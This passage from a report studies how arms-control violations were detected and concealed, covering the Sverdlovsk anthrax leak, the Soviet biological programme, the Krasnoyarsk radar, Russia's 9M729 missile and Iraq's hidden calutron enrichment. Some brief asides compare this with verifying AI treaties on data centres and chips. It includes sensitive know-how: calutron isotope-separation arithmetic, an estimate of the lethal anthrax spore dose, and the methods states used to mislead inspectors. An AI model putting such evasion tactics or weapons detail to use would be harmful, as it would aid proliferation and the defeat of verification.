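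The Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from animals with anthrax. Beecher (1980) reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* that the Carter administration had decided within days to reject this explanation categorically.

### Why scientists believed the meat story

Anthrax had been present among livestock around Sverdlovsk since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city died of it in April 1979. Local authorities behaved as if meat were the cause. They put up posters about uninspected meat, and confiscated and burned meat from vehicles entering the city. Two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented the official account in the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 on the skin, and 64 deaths. Their death toll was close to the true one, whereas rumours reaching the West had put it at 1,000 or more. Their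 account was false mainly about how the victims had caught the disease.

The timing also seemed to support the meat explanation. People kept falling ill for nearly six weeks, but scientists believed that inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within two to six days, so a single cloud of spores should have produced a short epidemic. A supply of contaminated meat could have kept infecting people for weeks. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency explained the long epidemic by supposing that the cloud killed the first victims and contaminated beef killed the later ones.

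Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the intelligence at the CIA's request and was not convinced. Much of it was second-hand stories from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped to discredit another American charge, made by the same agencies, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988), called the evidence for the two charges "largely discredited". Meselson told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

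He was wrong, but some of his distrust was justified. The CIA had cited the almost exclusive use of military forces as evidence of a weapons accident, and had passed on a claim that the authorities barred civilian doctors from treating victims. When Meselson's team eventually investigated on site, it found that civilian hospitals had treated the patients and that soldiers had taken little or no part in the public health response. The agencies had reached the right conclusion partly from false details, so an outside scientist who checked those details would have had good reason to doubt the conclusion too.

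### Reconstructing the plume

Meselson began asking to visit Sverdlovsk in the 1980s but did not get there until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate their families, along with gravestones, autopsy notes, hospital lists and interviews with survivors and relatives. Russian pathologists had kept autopsy evidence showing that the victims had inhaled the spores.

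Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, assembled data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where these people had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six patients had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into the strip.

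Five army reservists among the patients helped to date the release. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base inside it. The classes began at 8:30 on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the day, on that Monday or soon after.

The team then checked the weather records from the city's airport. The strip lay along a compass bearing of 330°, give or take 10°. Between 4 a.m. and 7 p.m. on 2 April, the wind came from between 320° and 350°. It came from that sector in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. The first people fell ill on 4 April, and livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Bad meat could hardly explain why the illnesses lined up with the wind.

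The epidemic's six-week length still needed explaining, because the incubation period had been estimated at two to six days. That estimate rested on very little human data. Meselson and colleagues pointed to experiments in which monkeys fell ill up to 90 days after inhaling anthrax, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. The longest incubation period among those who died in Sverdlovsk was 43 days.

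A critic had objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound than further away. Using a standard model of how a cloud disperses in the wind, the team calculated that the dose along the centre of the plume fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 kilometres. But the plume also widened over that distance, so the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of four.

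The size of the leak is much less certain. At a ceramics factory 2.8 kilometres downwind, about 2% of the workers in the pipe shop died. The US Defense Department had estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 spores would kill half of the people who inhaled them. If susceptibility varies between people as it did in a large monkey experiment, a death rate of 2% is 2.05 standard deviations below the median, and each tenfold change in dose moves the result by 0.7 of a standard deviation:

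*log₁₀(dose) = log₁₀(8,000) − 2.05 / 0.7 ≈ 0.97*

That is about nine spores per person. In the plume model, a worker there inhales roughly one in every 440 million spores released, which implies a leak of 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Other assumptions about the lethal dose raise the estimate 150-fold, to nearly a gram.

American weapons specialists thought this estimate absurdly low. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much. William Patrick, a veteran of the American programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the new figure. The disagreement mattered because a gram could have escaped from defensive research, but kilograms could not plausibly have. The map of victims shows where the spores came from, but not what the laboratory was doing with them.

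### Why the deaths did not settle the matter

That gap is much of the reason an accident that killed dozens of people did not end the argument. Even if the Soviet Union had admitted the leak in 1980, it could have said that Compound 19 was working on a vaccine, which the convention allowed. Officials at the site said this a decade later. To disprove that claim, an inspector would have needed to see the equipment and the quantities of anthrax inside. The convention gave nobody the right to enter, and the Soviet government gave unsatisfactory answers when the United States asked for more information.

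The publicity may also have made the programme harder to find. Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk, later said that the KGB chairman had asked for the production facilities there to be scrapped, but that the military moved the work to another region. Wampler and Blanton describe the new plant at Stepnogorsk, which made a more lethal strain, as a replacement for the capacity lost in Sverdlovsk.

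### Pasechnik's defection

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain while visiting France. He directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research centres. Kelly writes that by then Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence on the Soviet programme, but that it took a defector to make senior politicians act on it.

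Satellites could photograph the institutes, but the buildings and most of the equipment also had peaceful uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. Data centres pose a similar problem, since the same chips can run permitted and forbidden computations. Pasechnik could tell his debriefers what the work was for. He could also explain how institutes that looked unrelated were connected, and describe particular laboratories well enough for inspectors to know what to look for and which explanations to disbelieve.

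Soviet officials understood what the defector Vladimir Pasechnik could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. In December 1989, officials decided to go on blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested that Moscow might exchange some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

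The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading summary of the programme. Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman considers his role before that summary unclear, while Leitenberg writes that the Politburo had been discussing the programme since 1986 and is certain that Gorbachev knew it was illegal when he denied its existence. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as 15 times before July 1991. In August 1990 Shevardnadze's written talking points for a meeting with the US secretary of state still included "We have no biological weapons."

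### Inspections by invitation

Gorbachev agreed to let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes, including Pasechnik's own. Negotiating the terms took months, which gave the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the team arrived in January 1991, officials at Obolensk refused to open some laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said a milling machine was for grinding salt. The visitors could not examine documents and had to argue over taking samples. They left more suspicious than before, largely because they could compare these answers with what Pasechnik had told them.

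A second defector, Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), then confirmed that the hosts had been lying. He had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992 and had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side. His position let him see more of the programme than Pasechnik had. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and recalls supervising tests in which monkeys died of anthrax and plague.

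Insider accounts also need checking. Alibek told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak happened because workers forgot to replace a filter, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. The filter explanation is plausible, but the death toll is hard to reconcile with what happened at the ceramics factory, where 10 of about 450 people in the pipe shop became ill. Even if all 1.2 million residents had been exposed to the same dose as the people in the pipe shop, about 27,000 would have fallen ill. People nearer the source would have inhaled more, but the narrow plume could not have covered the whole city.

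Yeltsin, who had led an independent Russia since the end of 1991, told President George H. W. Bush privately in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, and said so publicly that spring. In April he signed a decree promising to observe the convention. Russia also gave the other parties a declaration about the old programme. Meselson told PBS's *Plague War* that the declaration described a decision to prepare for production on demand. But new defectors reported that work was continuing. Under pressure from London and Washington, Russia signed a joint statement in September 1992 that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time and set up working groups on other issues.

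The "trilateral process" that followed gave visitors more access than before, but Russian officials found ways to limit it. The agreement allowed four visits per round. Two of the first four sites, Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The Russians insisted that each organisation was a separate site, so seeing the building next door would have used up another visit. Inspectors still found large production halls built to withstand attack, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapons-filling lines. Kelly considered this good evidence of violations after 1975 and confirmation of what Pasechnik had said about those sites, although it did not include a "smoking gun".

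Russia also demanded visits in return, and its experts chose two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The experience alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry. Kelly thinks this contributed to the US decision in July 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have given the convention a verification system. Because the Soviet Union had hidden its weapons in a civilian industry, checking for violations meant opening that industry to inspection everywhere, and companies that had done nothing wrong objected.

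### Dating the stages

Counting from March 1975, the lags are:

| Stage | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | September 1975 | Press reports of a suspected violation | 6 months |
| Finding about one site | March 1980 | American assessment of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | 5 years |
| Finding about the programme | October 1989 to May 1990 | Pasechnik's debriefing | About 15 years |
| Exposure | Spring 1992 | Yeltsin's public statements | 17 years |
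| Admission | Spring 1992 | Yeltsin's public statements | 17 years |

The date of exposure is debatable. A Moscow weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, concluded in August 1990 that a military accident had caused the epidemic, but its report covered one laboratory, not the network around it. The two findings matter more than the exact date for judging how well detection worked. The five-year figure is correct under the definition used here, but it makes detection look better than it was, because the Americans had identified one military site and knew little about Biopreparat. The 15-year figure better measures how long the civilian cover lasted.

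It is hard to say when the response lag ended. Yeltsin's decree came 12 years after the first finding and about two years after the ambassadors' protest. But he left the officers who had run the programme in their posts, and in September 1992 Britain and the United States believed the programme was still running.

### The military laboratories

The visits of the 1990s covered the civilian side of the programme. Kelly regarded Biopreparat as the programme's periphery, which gave expertise and respectability to the military, and he never saw the centre. Talks on access to military sites dragged on until 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly also mentions a loss of will on all sides. The last step in the talks was a letter from the Russian foreign minister that April, which Washington did not answer.

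Western aid programmes later opened up Biopreparat's institutes and the agriculture ministry's facilities, and Leitenberg was satisfied that they had turned to legitimate work. In 2014, he wrote that three major defence ministry laboratories remained closed to outsiders and that the US government was still questioning Russia's compliance in its annual reports. Zilinskas found the military institutes still closed in 2016. Nobody outside Russia has been able to establish whether these laboratories ever stopped offensive work, what became of their cultures and designs, or whether and when the violation that began in 1975 ended. Kelly wrote in 2002 that Western experts disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival, and the visits had not settled the question.

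Russia has since withdrawn much of its admission. In 1998 a general in the defence ministry said the Sverdlovsk site had held only a few ampoules of anthrax, for testing vaccines. He had run a computer analysis of three possible causes of the outbreak, in which sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute scored highest. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law.

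## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, two breaches seen from outside

American satellites could photograph Biopreparat's institutes but could not show what went on inside them. The same limit affected two disputes over missile treaties. In each, the United States found the forbidden radar or missile fairly early, then spent years arguing with Moscow about what it was for or what it could do.

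### A rule about where radars may stand

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It limited each side to two small missile interceptor sites, reduced to one in 1974, so that neither could defend its whole territory. American officials reasoned that if both countries remained vulnerable to a devastating retaliatory strike, neither would have an incentive to strike first.

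A country planning to break the treaty could make interceptors and launchers in secret, store them and deploy them fairly quickly, but it could not do this with the large radars that track incoming warheads and pass the data to interceptors. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, quote an estimate that a Soviet radar of this kind took five to seven years to build and was too big to conceal from satellites. A new radar in a place the treaty did not allow would therefore give years of warning that a nationwide defence might be coming.

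But both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of an attack, and the same radar can do both jobs. Article VI therefore allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward cannot track warheads once they have passed over it, whereas one deep inland can follow them over the country's own territory. Satellites could also check compliance, because they can show where a radar stands and which way it faces.

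The rule was weak because it covered only radars meant for early warning. An agreed statement attached to the treaty let either side build large radars anywhere to track objects in space. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve such radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet side refused both. The treaty provided for no inspections. Each side relied on its national technical means and could take complaints to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

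### The site in Siberia

By 1979 the Soviet early-warning network had a gap facing north-east, towards the Pacific. That September the government approved a plan that included a new radar near Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Former Soviet officials say that planners first considered Norilsk, in the far north, where a radar could have closed the gap legally. But Norilsk was hard to reach, and building on its permafrost would have been expensive. These officials say the government knew that the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty, expected American satellites to find it soon after work began, and doubted that Washington would treat it as more than a technical violation.

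The radar had two buildings 840 metres apart, a transmitter and a receiver. The receiver was designed to be 86 metres high and 95 metres long. The radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across eastern Siberia, so it broke both parts of the rule.

### Why satellites missed it

American analysts identified the radar in July 1983, when the frame of the transmitter building was complete and radar modules already covered three-quarters of its face. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew when work had started, so the analysts estimated the date by comparing the site with similar radars whose construction they had followed. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) put the start two to two and a half years before the discovery, in the first half of 1981. The transmitter of one comparison radar, at Pechora,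 had reached a similar stage in March 1977, which the analysts estimated was two and a half years into construction.

The estimate may be too long. Podvig's Russian sources date the start of work at Pechora to September 1975, 18 months before March 1977. If that date is right, and the Americans had not noticed earlier site preparation, the same comparison would put the start at Krasnoyarsk in 1982. The lag from the start of construction to a finding was therefore between 1 and 2.5 years. The often-quoted date of 1979 is when the government approved the radar, before construction began.

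Even a year is a long time to miss a building as tall as a 20-storey block. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, published in March 1985, attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud did cover the receiver in the first photograph, but darkness is a poor explanation because the site is at about 58° north, roughly level with northern Scotland, and the sun rises there every day of the year.

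The supply of satellites probably mattered more. The United States searched large areas with the KH-9 Hexagon, which dropped its film back to Earth in capsules. According to The Space Review's *The flight of the Big Bird (part 4)*, one mission could usually photograph the entire Soviet Union if the weather allowed. The newer KH-11 could send a picture down within minutes, but a former official complains in The Space Review's *Above Top Secret* that it could send only a single strip or frame at a time. It worked best when analysts already knew where to point it.

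The Hexagon satellite launched in June 1980 operated for 261 days, until about March 1981. The United States then had no Hexagon in orbit until May 1982, a gap of more than a year in the period when construction of the radar probably began. It launched an older satellite adapted for wide searches in January 1982, but that mission had problems and the film may never have been recovered. The Hexagon launched in May 1982 worked until about December. Another was launched in June 1983, and analysts identified the radar the following month. The timing suggests that the new mission photographed it, though neither history of the satellites mentions the radar.

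The 1982 mission had about seven months to photograph the site but did not lead to the radar's discovery. Cloud may have blocked the view, or construction may not have gone far enough. Analysts may also have overlooked the radar on film, since each capsule held thousands of feet of it and they began with known targets such as rocket test ranges and airfields. Koch and colleagues think the intelligence agencies had no reason to give this region high priority. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the border, so the middle of Siberia was an unlikely place to look for one.

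A right to inspect Soviet sites would not have helped, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there.

### What the radar was for

The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission a few months after the discovery. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a secret report leaked to the *Washington Times* to describe the exchange. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides had settled the question. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space, including crewed Soviet spacecraft during flight and landing. The Soviet delegation also argued that nobody could judge whether the radar was legal until it was switched on.

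The space-tracking claim was a false defence, but it had some basis in fact. Any radar that can follow a warhead through space can also follow a satellite, and Podvig thinks this one would certainly have done so. But the radar's legality under the treaty depended on its purpose, which the Americans had to infer from its design and location.

The angle of the antennas was one of the better clues. They leaned back 20° from the vertical, like those of the known Soviet early-warning radars, which could follow objects from the horizon up to about 65° above it. A Soviet installation that tracked satellites used several antennas, tilted at 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, to cover the whole sky. Ellis also pointed out that the new radar resembled others that the Soviet Union had itself identified as early-warning radars, that it filled an obvious gap in their coverage, and that it could not observe Soviet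 spacecraft entering orbit or landing. (The outside of a data centre would reveal much less about its purpose.)

American agencies agreed from the start that the radar broke the treaty, but they disagreed about whether it was also meant for "battle management", which means tracking warheads and directing interceptors against them. Defense Department officials thought the location was ideal for this because the radar stood near Soviet long-range missile fields that a defence might protect. By the leaked report's calculations, a radar on the north-eastern border would also have given six minutes more warning of an attack, which suggests that the Soviet Union wanted more than warning from the site it chose.

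The Soviet Union most likely chose the radar's location to save money. A CIA report of June 1986 concluded that the radar's main mission was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the warning network. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, notes that the report also explained the odd location by its lower cost and access to transport. This matches what former Soviet officials said later, but the CIA did not release the report until 2000, so until then the public argument went on without some of the best evidence for the more innocent motive.

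The radar's size was also evidence against the battle-management theory, because an enemy could easily have destroyed such a large target. In 1986 the *New York Times* reported the agency's view under the headline *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. The Federation of American Scientists had made a similar point in March 1984, when it dismissed the issue as "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose". The Federation was probably right that one radar did not amount to a missile defence. But it went too far in suggesting that the violation depended on Soviet intentions, because even a radar built purely for early warning was illegal at that site.

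The official American charge became more serious over time. The president's report to Congress in January 1984 said that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty. The report of February 1985 dropped the qualification and added that Soviet activities as a whole suggested the country might be preparing to defend its national territory. By December 1988 the United States was calling the radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty. NATO allies accepted that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the warnings about a nationwide defence.

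The Soviet Union never built such a defence. It kept its permitted 100 launchers around Moscow and built no others. The gap in the north-east was not very dangerous, according to Podvig, because only missiles on American submarines in the Pacific could exploit it, and these were poorly suited to a disarming first strike. Koch and colleagues still regard the motive as unknown, but suggest that Soviet leaders may have wanted both to save money and to prepare for a wider defence.

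### Six years from finding to admission

Soviet officials admitted the violation privately long before they did so in public. Vitaly Katayev was a Central Committee staff member whose papers also document the biological weapons cover-up. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, published in translation by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans disputed the explanations they had received about space.

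From October 1985 the Soviet government offered to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States stopped work on its own large radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. It said these were illegal because they did not stand on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that both sites predated the treaty, which allowed it to modernise them.

In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was pressing for more openness, got permission to take several US congressmen, an American scientist and some journalists to the site. They took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and nobody stopped them. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, raised the possibility that the tour was a way to admit a mistake without saying so.

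The visit did not end the dispute. The congressmen judged that the building was an early-warning radar, unsuited to either space tracking, as the Soviets claimed, or battle management, the Pentagon's worst suspicion. But they thought construction was at too early a stage for the radar to count as a violation yet. The Reagan administration held that the violation began with construction, and it had the better argument. A large radar takes years to build, so treating construction as a violation gave years of warning before the radar worked.

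Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction in October 1987, and Secretary of State George Shultz told him that the radar had to be dismantled. The following month, the five senior officials who managed Soviet arms control policy signed a memorandum on what they might still get in exchange for the radar. As a last resort, they would remove its equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Gorbachev later made a similar offer, which would have left the buildings standing, and in September 1988 he proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. The United States refused.

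In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a clear violation. He blamed the military and said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. His account is hard to believe, since he had signed the memorandum of November 1987.

The admission came more than six years after the finding, and no new discovery about the radar prompted it. Koch and colleagues attribute the admission to American persistence and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations and more control over his armed forces. American threats seem to have had little effect. In March 1987 the administration called compliance with existing treaties an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty while the radar was still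 standing.

Demolition had not begun by February 1990, and a year later it was going more slowly than the United States had hoped. Russia then asked to turn what remained into a furniture factory, and the United States agreed in principle in April 1992. By February 1993 the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five. Commercial satellite photographs taken in 2017 show that the radar had been completely removed.

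### A missile tested in two halves

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it. Unlike the ABM Treaty, it let each side send inspectors to the other's territory, but only for 13 years. The ban continued after inspections ended in 2001.

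A banned cruise missile is much harder to recognise than a banned radar. The 1985 *Los Angeles Times* article warned that satellites could not distinguish between a cruise missile that could carry conventional explosive 300 miles to a ship and one that could carry a nuclear warhead 3,000 miles. Range depends largely on the fuel and engine inside the missile, so the best outside evidence comes from watching it fly.

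*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives Coats's November 2018 account of how Russia tried to make that evidence misleading. The Novator design bureau probably began developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s. Russia began flight tests in the late 2000s and had completed a full programme of them by 2015.

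Russia exploited an exception in the treaty when it tested the 9M729. The treaty allowed launches from a fixed launcher on land, at any range, if the country did not intend to base the missile on the ground. This let countries test missiles for ships or aircraft without taking them to sea or putting them on a plane. Russia first launched the 9M729 from a fixed launcher and flew it well over 500 kilometres. It then launched the same missile from a mobile launcher and kept those flights under 500 kilometres.

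Each series of flights looked legal by itself. The treaty allowed long flights for a naval missile, and short ones for a ground-based missile that could not reach 500 kilometres. But a single missile could not meet both conditions. If it was meant for mobile launchers on land, the long flights had shown that its range was illegal, even though it never flew that far from a mobile launcher.

A single flight would not have been enough to prove a violation, so the American case depended on showing that the two series involved the same missile. This was difficult because the 9M729 closely resembled other Novator missiles, and Russia was developing permitted missiles at the same test site. Coats said Russia probably expected the permitted missiles to provide cover. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that the two-part method helped explain why the Obama administration had not released "smoking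 gun" evidence sooner.

### Denial and the end of the treaty

The United States began raising the violation with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. In its compliance report that year, the State Department said that Russia had broken its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a banned cruise missile, but did not name the missile. Later reports added some detail and ruled out two other missiles that people might have confused with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), Washington said it had given Moscow the Russian designation for the vehicle that carried the launcher, the names of the companies involved, the coordinates of the tests, and information about Russian attempts to disguise the programme.

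Russia denied any violation and kept asking for more information. Coats interpreted this as an attempt to learn how the United States had caught it, but an innocent government would also have asked for evidence. According to Coats, Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its name, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then said the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty. As of November 2018, it had not answered American questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

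Russia made accusations of its own, which Coats called false. It said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, that target missiles used in American defence tests had a forbidden range, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The complaint about the launchers resembled the Krasnoyarsk dispute with the roles reversed. In both cases, everyone could see where the equipment was, and the two governments argued about what it could be used for.

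By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. President Donald Trump announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and Coats went to Brussels in November to brief NATO officials (AFP, *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*, 2018). Coats publicly described the tests on 30 November, after the decision to withdraw (Johnson's Russia List, *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*). The treaty ended in August 2019 without Russia having admitted a violation.

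### Dating the two breaches

| Stage | Krasnoyarsk radar | Lag | 9M729 missile | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Construction, 1981 or 1982 | – | First flight tests, late 2000s | – |
| Finding | July 1983 | 1 to 2½ years | By 2014 at the latest | About 5 to 7 years at most |
| Exposure | By January 1984 | 1½ to 3 years | November 2018 | About 9 to 11 years |
| Admission | October 1989 | 7 to 9 years | None | – |

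The dates for the missile are rough because Coats gave no exact date for the first test. The violation also has no single obvious start. The treaty did not forbid design work, so development in the mid-2000s was not a violation. A long flight from a fixed launcher was illegal only if Russia already intended to put the missile on land. Counting from the first mobile launch would shorten every lag, but the United States has not said when that launch took place.

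The exposure date is also debatable. The 2014 accusation was public but gave outsiders almost no evidence to examine. People could identify the missile once its name was released in 2017, but they didn't learn how Russia had combined the tests until the November 2018 statement.

The public had to trust the American account of the 9M729's range because it could not see the flight data. The Krasnoyarsk radar had been easier to judge from outside because its location and the direction it faced were visible, and visitors could photograph the building. To prove the missile's range publicly, the United States would have had to publish its tracking of particular flights. That would have shown Russia which tests American sensors could follow, and perhaps how to hide later ones.

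## Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and undeclared nuclear work under inspection

American analysts had to judge the Krasnoyarsk radar from satellite images because they had no right to enter the site. In Iraq, nuclear inspectors did have a right of entry, and throughout the 1980s they regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. Iraqi scientists working at Tuwaitha were developing a way to make bomb material.

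The IAEA's inspectors got their authority from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material.

### What inspectors checked before 1991

Safeguards worked much like a financial audit. Inspectors visited the places where a state had declared uranium or plutonium, compared the operator's books with the state's reports, counted fuel items, and weighed or sampled loose material. Between visits, they relied on seals and cameras to reveal whether anyone had opened a store or moved fuel. At the end of each accounting period they worked out how much was missing:

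*unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a store starts with 40 kg, receives 10 kg and ships 5 kg, it should hold 45 kg. If inspectors measure only 43 kg, they have to decide whether the 2 kg difference is a measurement error or a diversion.

An audit of this kind can only find whether listed material is missing. If a state secretly imports uranium and never records it, the books still balance. The standard safeguards agreement gave the IAEA the right and duty to cover all nuclear material in a country, declared or not. But on routine visits inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" where the state stored or processed declared material, and they did not examine the rest of the site.

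The agency could request a special inspection outside declared facilities if it had grounds for suspicion, but by 1991 it had never used this power to search for an undeclared site. It had no satellites of its own, and governments rarely shared intelligence with it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) attributes repeated failures to find undeclared facilities to this focus on declared ones.

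### Iraq's calutrons

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that had not yet started up. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret in about 1982. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share, to about 90% for a typical weapon.

Iraq put most of its effort into electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them, and sends them through a magnetic field that bends their path into a curve. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the mass, so uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve than uranium-238:

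*√(235 / 238) ≈ 0.9937*

The difference is about 0.6%. Iraq's larger magnets bent the beam into a curve with a radius of 120 cm. After half a circle, an atom is two radii, or 240 cm, from where it entered, so the two isotopes land about 1.5 cm apart, far enough for separate containers to catch them.

The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then moved to cheaper methods and published much of the calutron design. In the 1980s, Western governments were watching for purchases of centrifuge parts, and hardly anyone expected a country to revive a slow technique from the 1940s that used so much electricity. Much of the equipment was also unremarkable, since a magnet pole is basically a large piece of iron.

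Iraqi scientists developed the calutrons in buildings at Tuwaitha that held no declared material, so IAEA inspectors had no routine reason to enter them. The inspectors checked the reactor fuel about twice a year. At their last check before the war, in November 1990, they correctly found all of it present. Meanwhile, Iraq had built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was preparing another at Ash Sharqat.

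Iraq also cheated inside its declared facilities. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes how Iraqi scientists secretly made uranium oxide fuel, irradiated it in a Soviet-built research reactor that was under safeguards, and chemically separated the plutonium. They obtained only a few grams, far less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But inspectors had missed violations in buildings they visited as well as in those they did not.

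### Seven weeks of searching

Foreign intelligence did only a little better than the IAEA at detecting Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq the following January. According to the US Air Force's later survey of the campaign, planners had only two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing started. After the war, inspectors found more than 20 sites connected with the programme, 16 of them major.

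Iraq had held foreign hostages at important sites, including Tuwaitha, to deter attacks. After their release, American laboratories reportedly tested the clothes of some of them and found particles of enriched uranium, one of the first clues to Iraq's undeclared nuclear work.

In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its weapons of mass destruction. The resolution required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect it, and set up a Special Commission that could send inspectors to other places. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it submitted a list that, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covered only material the IAEA already knew about, plus 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. David Kay, who led three of the inspection teams, said that "just about every detail"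 Baghdad supplied was misleading, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

The first team worked from 14 to 22 May, mostly at Tuwaitha, and made one short-notice visit to Tarmiya. Around this time, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the calutrons to American officials. Analysts then knew what to look for in satellite images, and saw Iraqi crews moving large discs from site to site.

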